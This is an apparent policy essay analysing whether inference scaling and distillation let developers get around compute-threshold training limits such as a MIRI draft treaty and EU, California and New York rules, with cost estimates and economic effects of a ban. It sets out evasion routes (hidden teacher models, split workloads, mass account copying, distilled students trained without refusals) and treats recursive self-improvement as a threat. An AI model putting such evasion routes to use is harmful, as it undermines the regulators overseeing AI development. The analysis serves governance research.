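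If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times its normal inference compute, the four extra orders of magnitude are equivalent to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. The model would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. With that much extra inference, a model exactly at MIRI's ban threshold would match one trained with slightly more compute than Grok 4.

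Ord doesn't think anyone could simply do this today. Many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference achieves nothing, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference might waste most of it. Raising the plateau takes research, but that research was moving quickly, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Ord's February essay warned that inference scaling could "break" the strategy of using compute thresholds, but the October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says only that it complicates the strategy. Gains from inference scaling often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

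#### Testing the rule against MIRI's thresholds

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument on public benchmark results during a fellowship at MIRI and found that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. This is the inverse of Ord's rule, since 1/1.4 ≈ 0.7. The estimate comes from a set of difficult science questions, on which the models with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% and those with ten times more needed 111,300. But those figures differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so evading a training limit seems to require somewhat less extra inference than the estimate suggests.

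It may be better still when measured in FLOP, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters, so each of its tokens takes less compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) accounts for this by giving smaller models more attempts within the same inference budget.

Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They took about 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so they lie on either side of MIRI's ban threshold. The larger model scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from extra reasoning on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. This is only one pair of models at a few settings, but the comparison is better controlled than one between old and new models because both came from the same developer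 on the same day.

Scores eventually levelled off in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, but AISI saw no levelling off in many of its hacking tests. These results are compatible because the public benchmarks mostly ask a model to answer questions in one go, and because Ruiloba Portilla left out repeated attempts with filtering, the method that helps most when an attacker can see what worked. The public data are also limited, and most of the training-compute figures for closed models are estimates.

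A related dispute is over how much recent progress came from inference. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, another essay by Ord, examines a reasoning model's gain of 34 percentage points on hard mathematics problems. It finds that 6 points came from better answers of the same length and 28 (82%) from reasoning up to 30 times longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks take more computation, just as they take a person more hours, so extra spending should count as inference scaling only if it rises relative to the cost of human labour. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, a reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong, finds no increase in AI spending relative to human cost across successive frontier models. The length of task that models could do kept doubling about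 every three months even with AI spending held to 1/32 of the human cost.

If that's right, better models have driven most of the progress on long tasks, and heavy inference offers a further gain that few users have taken so far. A training limit would then stop the main source of progress, but people could still get the further gain from inference after the limit took effect.

#### Using inference to train the next model

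Ruiloba Portilla worries more about Ord's other scenario, in which a developer gives a model extra inference so that it produces better answers, trains a new model to produce answers of that quality without the extra inference, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to zero against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Even without search it reached 3,055, so training had built much of the benefit of search into the model.

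Nobody knows whether this works as well for language models. Most useful work lacks the clear winner that a game of Go has, and Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for it are improving, since developers are making models smaller and the cost of a fixed level of performance on a broad set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year. That figure drops to about 27-fold with a different averaging method and without the first reasoning model, which was unusually expensive.

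A training limit can cover this process because the process ends in training. But AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds, by Ord's figures, so a cap on each training run could miss nearly all of the training unless the authorities added the rounds together. A company could also go through the rounds without releasing a model, so Ord wants companies to disclose their current capabilities and the improvements they plan.

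### One harmful project and a billion users

Suppose ten times the inference can replace ten times the training. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens takes about 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just below MIRI's ban threshold. The trained model needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token.

A small group with a harmful project might normally use a billion tokens. Using ten billion instead takes an extra 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $1,300 at MIRI's price for training. Even if the chips are only a sixth as efficient at generating text as they are at training, the extra cost is under $8,000. A training run ten times larger would have been illegal and would have cost about $10 million.

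If a billion people each used the same model for 5,000 tokens a day, the service would need 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Using ten times as much inference would add 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. This extra computation would cost about $6 million a day, or $2.3 billion a year, and around six times as much at the lower efficiency. Within a day and a half, it would exceed the total computation used for the larger training run.

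Developers usually increase a model's parameters and its data together, so a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times the parameters and costs about 3.2 times as much per token. Heavy inference on the smaller model would still cost this service about $1.7 billion a year more than running the larger one, before allowing for the lower efficiency. The company might also be unable to get the chips for heavy inference. Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Luke Emberson found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

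So substituting inference compute for training compute helps the harmful project more than the mass service. A narrow limit is supposed to do the opposite, stopping dangerous uses without affecting ordinary customers.

The comparison slightly understates how much companies could use inference-time scaling, because they don't have to spend ten times as much on every request. A company that does so only for the hardest 1% of requests raises its total inference spending by 9%. A drug company or an engineering firm could afford heavy inference on a few valuable problems for the same reason that an attacker could. Inference-time scaling would therefore reduce the economic loss from a training ban, mainly for businesses with hard problems and money to spend on them.

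### Dangers that need many copies

Some dangers require more than a few successful tasks. The fear behind many training limits is recursive self-improvement through automated AI research, which would take a large number of AI copies working for months rather than one very good answer.

If each copy of a model needs 100 times as much inference computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. A data centre that could have run 100,000 automated researchers would run 1,000, or the same 100,000 at a hundredth of the speed. Ord adds that the first systems able to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study them. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one also has to pay for the extra inference.

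But a thousand automated researchers would still be a sizeable laboratory, and inference keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If costs fell 27-fold a year, as in Ruiloba Portilla's data, they would offset a hundredfold penalty in about 17 months. A ban would slow that fall, since part of it comes from training better small models, but cheaper hardware and more efficient software for running models would continue to lower costs.

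Large-scale hacking lies somewhere in between. Finding a new way into a system is hard, but somebody only has to do it once, and the attacker can check the result. Exploiting it on a million computers takes many copies of the AI, but each has an easier job. An attacker could use heavy inference for the first part and ordinary inference, or no AI at all, for the second.

Building a biological weapon also takes only one successful project, but a model can't easily check its own design because that requires laboratory work. The evidence from hacking and programming therefore probably doesn't fully apply. This is only slightly reassuring, since a patient group could do the laboratory work itself and report the results to the model.

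### The strongest models are already exempt

The MIRI draft exempts existing models, so someone could apply inference-time scaling to a model above the threshold instead of starting with one below it, as the objection usually assumes. The strongest existing models also seem to benefit most from large inference budgets.

By Ord's rule, a model as large as Grok 4 with 100 times the inference would perform like one trained with about 10^28 FLOP, though its performance might plateau before then. But Barnett's judgement that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous holds only for the inference budgets people have tried, and a model that looks safe after two million tokens may not be safe after fifty million.

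### Limiting inference without reaching every customer

A government that leaves inference unrestricted accepts that models can become more capable after the training limit begins. Restricting inference would require it to supervise the data centres, and perhaps the customers, that a narrow limit was supposed to leave alone. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects this kind of dilemma as progress depends less on pre-training, and warns that rules may be either ineffective or overbearing. Several proposals would restrict only part of inference.

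Counting all inference towards the threshold would push almost every popular product over it. The service in the example would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than two days without anyone doing anything dangerous. Ord objects that a training threshold picks out dangerous models, whereas a combined one would also depend on how people use them. A harmless model could cross the combined threshold just by being popular, while a dangerous one that a small group used in private would stay under it.

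Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and adding one at about 10^24 for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This distinction mattered when few models could reason at length. Now that leading developers routinely train their models to do so, the lower threshold would in practice become the main one. It would also not cover someone who made thousands of attempts with an ordinary model and kept the one that worked. Ord accepts that the rule would be more complicated and its boundary less clear.

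An authority could set the training threshold low enough to allow for extra inference. It could assume that people will use 100 times the normal inference, which by Ord's rule is worth about 25 times the training compute. To prevent anything equivalent to a 10^26 run, it would then set the threshold at 4 × 10^24. This requires no supervision of inference, and it gives MIRI a better reason for a low threshold than uncertainty alone. But it would restrict everyone who wants to train a medium-sized model, and it does nothing about existing models, which already exceed the threshold.

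**Declared budgets and tests.** Caparelli Piochi would make providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. The EU's code of practice already tells developers to take inference into account when they assess a model. Such tests fit well in a system of duties. But a limit on each call does very little to restrain an agent that can make hundreds of calls, and nobody can enforce the limit on a person who has downloaded the model.

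**Duties on very large workloads.** A treaty could require a report, or permission, for any single project that uses more than, for example, 10^23 FLOP of inference. With a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 10,000 agents each generating 50 tokens a second would reach that threshold in about 12 days. The rule would cover large-scale automated research without affecting chatbot users. It would also be easier to administer than general monitoring. Ansari notes that rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers were designed for large, long-running jobs and are much harder to apply to many small requests.

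A developer could try to split the work among several accounts or providers. This is easy with independent attempts, because they don't need to communicate, but harder with a team of agents that share their results. Inspectors would also need to know that a large job was inference and not training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that inspectors can currently tell the two apart by their patterns of computation, but that this may become less reliable as inference and training grow more alike.

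The reporting line has a bigger weakness with small workloads. One of AISI's longest hacking attempts, at 100 million tokens, would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP with the same model, or one five-thousandth of the reporting line. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could finish it in about seven hours, even at 5% of their peak speed. Lowering the line to 10^19 FLOP would cover such attempts, but it would also cover any programmer who left a coding agent running on a big project.

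A workload rule is therefore useful against dangers that need many copies, but it can't stop a single harmful project. To prevent one, the authorities would have to establish that the exempt models aren't dangerous even with a very large inference budget. AISI is working on a way to judge how large a budget a test needs, by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. In AISI's hacking tests, most models were still reaching harder tasks as their budgets grew.

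## Whether distillation defeats a training limit

Developers can also get a more capable model without a large training run by distillation, which means training a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers. Training the teacher may have taken hundreds of times as much compute, but the teacher has already been trained, and the student's run can be small enough to stay below a threshold.

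This is a serious objection to rules that add duties above a threshold, but a weaker one to a ban, because a ban stops people from training stronger teacher models.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. The teacher answers each one, preferably with its reasoning written out. The developer discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as with any other text.

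A developer with full access to the teacher can get more out of each token. Before a model writes a token, it gives a probability to every token it could write next, and the student can learn to match all of these. Training then minimises

L = −Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log q_t(v)

where L is the loss, t runs over the positions in the text, v runs over every token in the vocabulary, p_t(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and q_t(v) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

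If the teacher gives 60% to "large" and 35% to "big", the student learns that both words fit, whereas the finished text would contain only one. When the developer has only the text, p is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, and the formula becomes the ordinary loss for training on text. Strictly speaking, only training on the teacher's probabilities is distillation, but lawmakers and companies also use the word for training on its text.

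Epoch AI points out that producing a student model takes compute for three things: training the teacher, running the teacher to generate training material, and training the student. Most rules count only the compute for training the student. The EU also counts some of the compute for generating the material, since it includes private synthetic data.

The last two can be tiny. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Training a student with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes

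6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

which costs less than $1,000 at MIRI's price. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so writing the material takes another 3 × 10^20. Together that is roughly a four-thousandth of the compute that went into R1.

### How much ability carries over

In 2025, DeepSeek tested whether a small model needs a teacher. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on material generated mostly by R1, and another copy directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 47.0% for the other. It also scored higher on difficult science questions (62.1% to 55.0%) and on programming (57.2% to 40.2%).

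DeepSeek concluded that distillation takes less computing power than reinforcement learning and improves a small model more, but that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's comparison probably makes reinforcement learning look worse than it is. Two months later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that relied heavily on reinforcement learning and scored 79.5% on AIME. But Alibaba had fine-tuned it first, possibly on another model's answers.

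DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. The scores below are those Epoch AI lists. The students' compute figures are estimates that assume 18 trillion training tokens, the most Alibaba reported for this model family.

| Model | Total training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
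| 32-billion student | About 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | About 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion student | About 8 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | About 2 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Counting its original pre-training, the largest student took nearly as much compute as R1, though the step that trained it to reason took almost none. The 7-billion-parameter student is more worrying for a treaty. Its total compute is below the MIRI draft agreement's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, yet it scored 55.5% on AIME, where GPT-4o scored about 9% in DeepSeek's tests. It fell much further behind R1 on the science questions than on the easier mathematics, probably because a small model can store less knowledge.

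The savings therefore depend on which abilities the developer wants to keep. Epoch AI finds that distilling from R1 reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on the science questions and a hundred or more on mathematics. The evidence for broad ability is patchier. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several but less than ten, and would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept all of the teacher's broad abilities.

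In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation could reduce the compute a student model needs by up to a factor of ten. Their examples range from students that needed 60% less compute to one that needed 50 times less, and many are small models that predate reasoning training.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, found that distillation beats ordinary pre-training if the teacher already exists or will train many students, but only up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. If a developer has to build a teacher for a single student, ordinary pre-training is generally better. A ban that exempts old models meets the first condition, because developers can use those models as teachers.

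### Copying from closed models

The teacher can be another company's model. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Next Web reported. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including those three, of copying American models on a huge scale. The agencies' joint advisory called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

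Some of the agencies' dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of this. The copying could still have happened, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on the advisory for how much any particular model gained from it.

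People who build models tend to think the gain is smaller. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert argues that developers use distilled answers mainly to start post-training. They fine-tune on around a million prompts with good answers, which teaches the model habits of reasoning, and then still have a lot of reinforcement learning to do. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model than one would expect, rather than the strongest one. Beren, whose company Zyphra also uses distillation, likewise thinks the big improvements come from reinforcement learning (*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, 2026).

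The agencies state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on K3. Both could be partly right if Moonshot collected the data but got little out of it.

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough check on this. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in capability was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of 15^(1/3) ≈ 2.5 in four months. Many of the companies behind open models have around a tenth of the leaders' compute, so to be only four months behind, they would have to make up the remaining factor of about four in some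 other way.

That fits with distillation reducing the compute followers need by several times, but doesn't prove that distillation is the cause. The followers also read the leaders' papers and hire their staff. They may also spend a larger share of their compute on training, which would leave less of a gap to explain.

### Duties and bans

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses it to train a student with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, the company owes safety duties for the teacher if it puts the teacher on the market. The student is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the company doesn't owe those duties for it unless the Commission designates the student. In California, the company wouldn't have to publish the short report on the student.

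Yet distillation does defeat the threshold here, because the student may be able to do much of what made the teacher worth regulating. The student may also be less safe, since the developer chooses which answers to train it on and can leave out the refusals.

If a treaty had banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, nobody could legally have trained a teacher model above that limit, and the student would have had to learn from a weaker one. Distillation normally brings a student close to its teacher's abilities but not beyond them. Under a ban, it can therefore give many more people access to models nearly as capable as the best existing ones, but it does little to create new abilities.

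A student can sometimes surpass its teacher if it goes on to train by reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", an agent first imitates its teachers and then improves by trial and error. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which such a student matched an agent trained from scratch after about a tenth as many steps, and ended up performing 42% better than that agent. The experiment used small agents in simulated environments, but developers of language models do much the same when they distil first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. The treaty's limit on the student's own training compute restricts this improvement, so the limit has to include compute used for reinforcement learning.

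#### Old models as teachers

The MIRI draft exempts models that already exist, so these would remain available as teachers. A developer could use just under 10^24 FLOP to train a new student on the outputs of Grok 4, which used about 500 times as much compute. Even if distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, the student would perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. It could come much closer to Grok 4 in a narrow field such as mathematics.

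A developer could also distil one exempt model into another. The draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP per run, which is 130 times the compute it took to train the 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them would take 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the cap. To stop distillation, the cap would have to be below 10^21 FLOP, which would also stop a lot of ordinary fine-tuning.

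Distillation from an exempt model matters more when the teacher is closed. Anyone who can distil an open-weight model can also use it directly, so distilling it adds little beyond a student that costs less to run. The owner of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and shut the model down, but nobody else can do this to a student that someone runs on a private server. If a treaty authority found an old closed model to be dangerous and suspended it, any models that others had already distilled from it would stay in use.

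The ban would therefore hold back the best models while the rest caught up. This is tolerable unless the exempt models are dangerous, in which case distillation makes the exemption considerably worse.

#### Teachers that stay inside the company

Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, one that a developer trains above the threshold and never releases. The developer sells only its students.

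In 2025, Meta distilled two smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth, and released them while Behemoth was still in training. It probably did this to save running costs rather than to avoid regulation. Based on Meta's figures for parameters and tokens, Behemoth would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, while the smaller models took roughly 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between Behemoth and the two smaller models.

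If a developer keeps the teacher model internal, a rule whose duties begin on release does not cover it. A rule that also covers internal models would apply, but authorities can enforce it only if they can find the model.

An advantage of a ban is that training the hidden teacher is a violation, whether or not the company ever releases it. The MIRI draft leaves one gap, because it would exempt an unreleased model that a company finished just before the start date. The company could then use that model to train and release better and better students for some time, all legally. To outsiders, this would look like progress that the ban was supposed to have stopped, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether it came from the old teacher, a new algorithm or a secret training run.

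The students should stop improving once they have nearly caught up with the teacher, unless the company uses extra inference to improve the teacher's answers. Ord mentions suggestions that OpenAI may have trained o3 this way, on many runs of o1.

### What the remedies reach

#### Counting the teacher's compute

The most direct remedy is to count the teacher's training compute as well as the student's. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a simple version: any student of a teacher above the threshold must meet the same rules as the teacher, even if the teacher is secret. This would cover the student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the students of hidden teachers if anyone found out about them.

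The rule would also cover a hospital that trained a small model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot. It would even cover almost every new language model, because the internet text they are trained on includes some written by models above the threshold. Exempting students that got only a small share of their training data from a teacher would exempt too much. R1's 4 billion tokens made a large difference to the Qwen models, though they were only about 0.02% of the 18 trillion tokens those models may already have been trained on. The rule would have to depend on what the data was for, perhaps by covering anyone who deliberately collects a strong model's reasoning to train a general model.

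As part of a ban, the remedy would be very severe, because it would forbid developers to train almost any new model, even small ones that nobody has reason to fear, on the output of the exempt models.

Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. This is easier to administer because the regulator doesn't need to know how large the teacher was. But the savings from distillation vary too much for a single factor to suit every model. The 7-billion-parameter student would still fall below the lower EU threshold, while a general model that saved only a factor of three would face too strict a threshold.

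American lawmakers aren't moving in this direction. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definitions don't mention distillation. It would let an official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

#### The clause that New York removed

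New York briefly adopted a distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) had two definitions of a frontier model. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model distilled from one of those, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

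The clause was narrower than it seems, because the act placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. If OpenAI had distilled its own frontier model, the student model would have been covered. An outside company that spent $6 million on a student of the same model would have owned a frontier model but had no duties, unless spending on other frontier models had brought its total above $100 million.

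The clause also applied only to students of models in the first group. If a developer had distilled a frontier model and then distilled the student, the second student would have been outside the definition. A student that cost less than $5 million wasn't covered either, however capable it was.

Cooley confirms that the March 2026 amendments removed the clause. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model only by its compute. That compute includes later training of an existing model, so a company that continues training a large model can still cross the threshold. If a company trains a separate small model on the large one's answers, only the small model's compute counts.

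#### Limiting access to a model's answers

A closed model's owner can make copying harder. The American agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. Hiding the model's reasoning probably helps most. Lambert says the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning text.

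Watching for heavy users won't be enough to catch copiers. If somebody spread 4 billion tokens over the 24,000 accounts Anthropic described, each account would need only about 167,000 tokens. An ordinary customer using 5,000 tokens a day would use that many in just over a month. Stricter checks would catch more copiers but also more honest customers, who might then get altered answers without knowing it.

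Governments can also punish the copiers. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee approved a bill in April 2026 that would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a trade blacklist for Chinese companies that covertly distil models on an industrial scale (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

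None of this does much about open-weight teachers, because using them requires no account and nobody can monitor their answers. American companies use them too. For example, Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

Access limits also fit badly with an international agreement. A country that gives up training a frontier model will want reliable access to the exempt ones, and it is unlikely to trust that access if the owners are allowed to hide the models' reasoning, alter their answers or close accounts on suspicion. A treaty could let members distil freely below the threshold and keep the access limits for countries that refuse to sign.

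### Would slowing the leaders slow the followers?

Distillation also gives supporters of a limit an argument. If followers depend on copying the leaders, slowing the leaders slows the followers too. The AI Futures Project argues that American rules would slow Chinese companies even if China didn't match them, because those companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

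The project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. Chinese developers would close that gap in the same time after an American halt if they could keep up their present speed on their own. The project thinks they would take about a year, which implies that they would slow to between one third and two thirds of their present speed, assuming they now advance about as fast as the leaders.

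The American agencies have strengthened this argument, presumably without meaning to. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, as they say, an American slowdown would also slow China considerably.

The usual reply is that followers would develop their own methods. DeepSeek has already produced some, including GRPO, a reinforcement-learning technique. Followers can also rebuild systems they can't copy. Epoch AI notes that a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. Beren adds that China has plenty of experts who could write the training data its companies now get from American models. Producing the data this way would be slower and more expensive, but nothing fundamental prevents it.

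Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute will develop new methods faster than the leaders, because testing ideas also takes a lot of compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined. This gap is a good reason to expect the smaller companies to stay behind while the leaders keep advancing. It matters less if the leaders stop, because followers can then catch up even if they progress slowly.

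The followers would also no longer learn from the leaders' releases which methods work, and hiring experts can't replace that knowledge. When OpenAI released o1, every other developer learned that reasoning training worked and was worth paying for. A company at the frontier has to learn such things from its own expensive experiments, many of which will fail.

The followers would probably slow down, but by less than the agencies' account suggests. Lambert and Beren both think that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, and a developer can do reinforcement learning without a teacher model. Followers could also keep distilling from the old models for a while. A country outside an international ban would therefore find it harder to catch up, but could still do so if it had enough chips. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the other governments would have about a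 year to persuade China to join.

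## What the limits would cost outside the covered runs

China would be easier to persuade if a training limit did little harm. Supporters say it would do little, because most economic use of AI comes from running existing models, and every chatbot and coding tool would keep working on the day a limit began. But people would go without better models, investors would have paid for data centres expecting those models, and new sellers would find it harder to compete with old ones. Inspectors would also have to monitor a great deal of computing that the limit leaves legal.

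### Where the computing goes

The largest training runs use a small part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), and that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million by then. OpenAI's chips were therefore about 13% of Nvidia's sales. If final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, they used at most about 3% of the chips Nvidia had sold.

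Inside the AI companies, however, research and training usually take more computing than customers do.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% | Estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | Estimate from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 73% | About 27% | IPO filing |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% | 21% | IPO filing |
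| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | IPO filing |

These figures, except OpenAI's, are shares of spending on computing. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures for the other three companies and calls its Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative. For 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Anthropic's half-year total, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. This is consistent with *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which reports that less than a third went to customers. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but this exceeds the filing's total for all computing, so it probably includes other research costs.

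Most of this research would stay legal under a ban on the largest runs, since many experiments are small enough to be allowed. But companies do a lot of them to prepare for the next big run, and would have less reason to fund them if that run were illegal. At OpenAI, experiments used more computing than final training runs did. A rule that directly stops a few percent of the world's AI computing could therefore make more than half of a developer's computing budget much less worthwhile.

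### What existing models earn

Existing models support a large business. Kahn reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80, before salaries, research and other costs. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had positive cash flow in the first half and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

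OpenAI's accounts looked much worse in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relies on leaked accounts. Some of the spending went to research on future models, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI's existing models were unprofitable.

These figures don't show how long customers would keep paying for models that stopped improving. Anthropic's growth gives a hint. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue rose about 14-fold while the cost of serving customers rose about 2.4-fold, so revenue per dollar of serving cost rose about sixfold. If the company had merely sold the same service to more people, revenue and cost would have risen roughly together.

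Some of the difference probably came from running models more efficiently, but much of it may have come from better models doing work that businesses would pay more for. If a ban had frozen Anthropic's models in mid-2025, the company would still have had customers, but it would probably have missed much of that growth. So the claim that most economic use survives is true of today's use, but much less certain for the use people would otherwise make of AI two years from now.

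### How much would people lose without better models?

Some people argue that existing models have hardly begun to affect the economy, and they usually compare AI to electric motors. Factories didn't get most of the productivity gain from electric motors until around forty years after the first public power stations opened, because owners had to redesign buildings and workflows around them. A hospital or an insurer that adopts AI likewise has to connect it to old records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. None of this work requires a new model, and it could occupy many firms for years.

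The models also have abilities that few customers use. In AISI's tests, the best models finished much longer hacking tasks when given larger inference budgets, and the same is probably true of other work that a computer can check.

The opposite view is that much of AI's value lies in models not yet built, and developers spend as if they believe it. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

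Competition between developers makes a company's fear of standing still weaker evidence against a treaty. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to customers disliking several Claude Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. When a customer switches from Claude to Astra, Anthropic loses revenue, but the work still gets done. Under a ban that bound every developer, nobody would lose customers to a rival's larger new model, so the company's fear overstates the cost to everyone else. Revenue can also understate that cost, because a better model might help chemists find a drug worth far more to patients than the chemists paid for the model.

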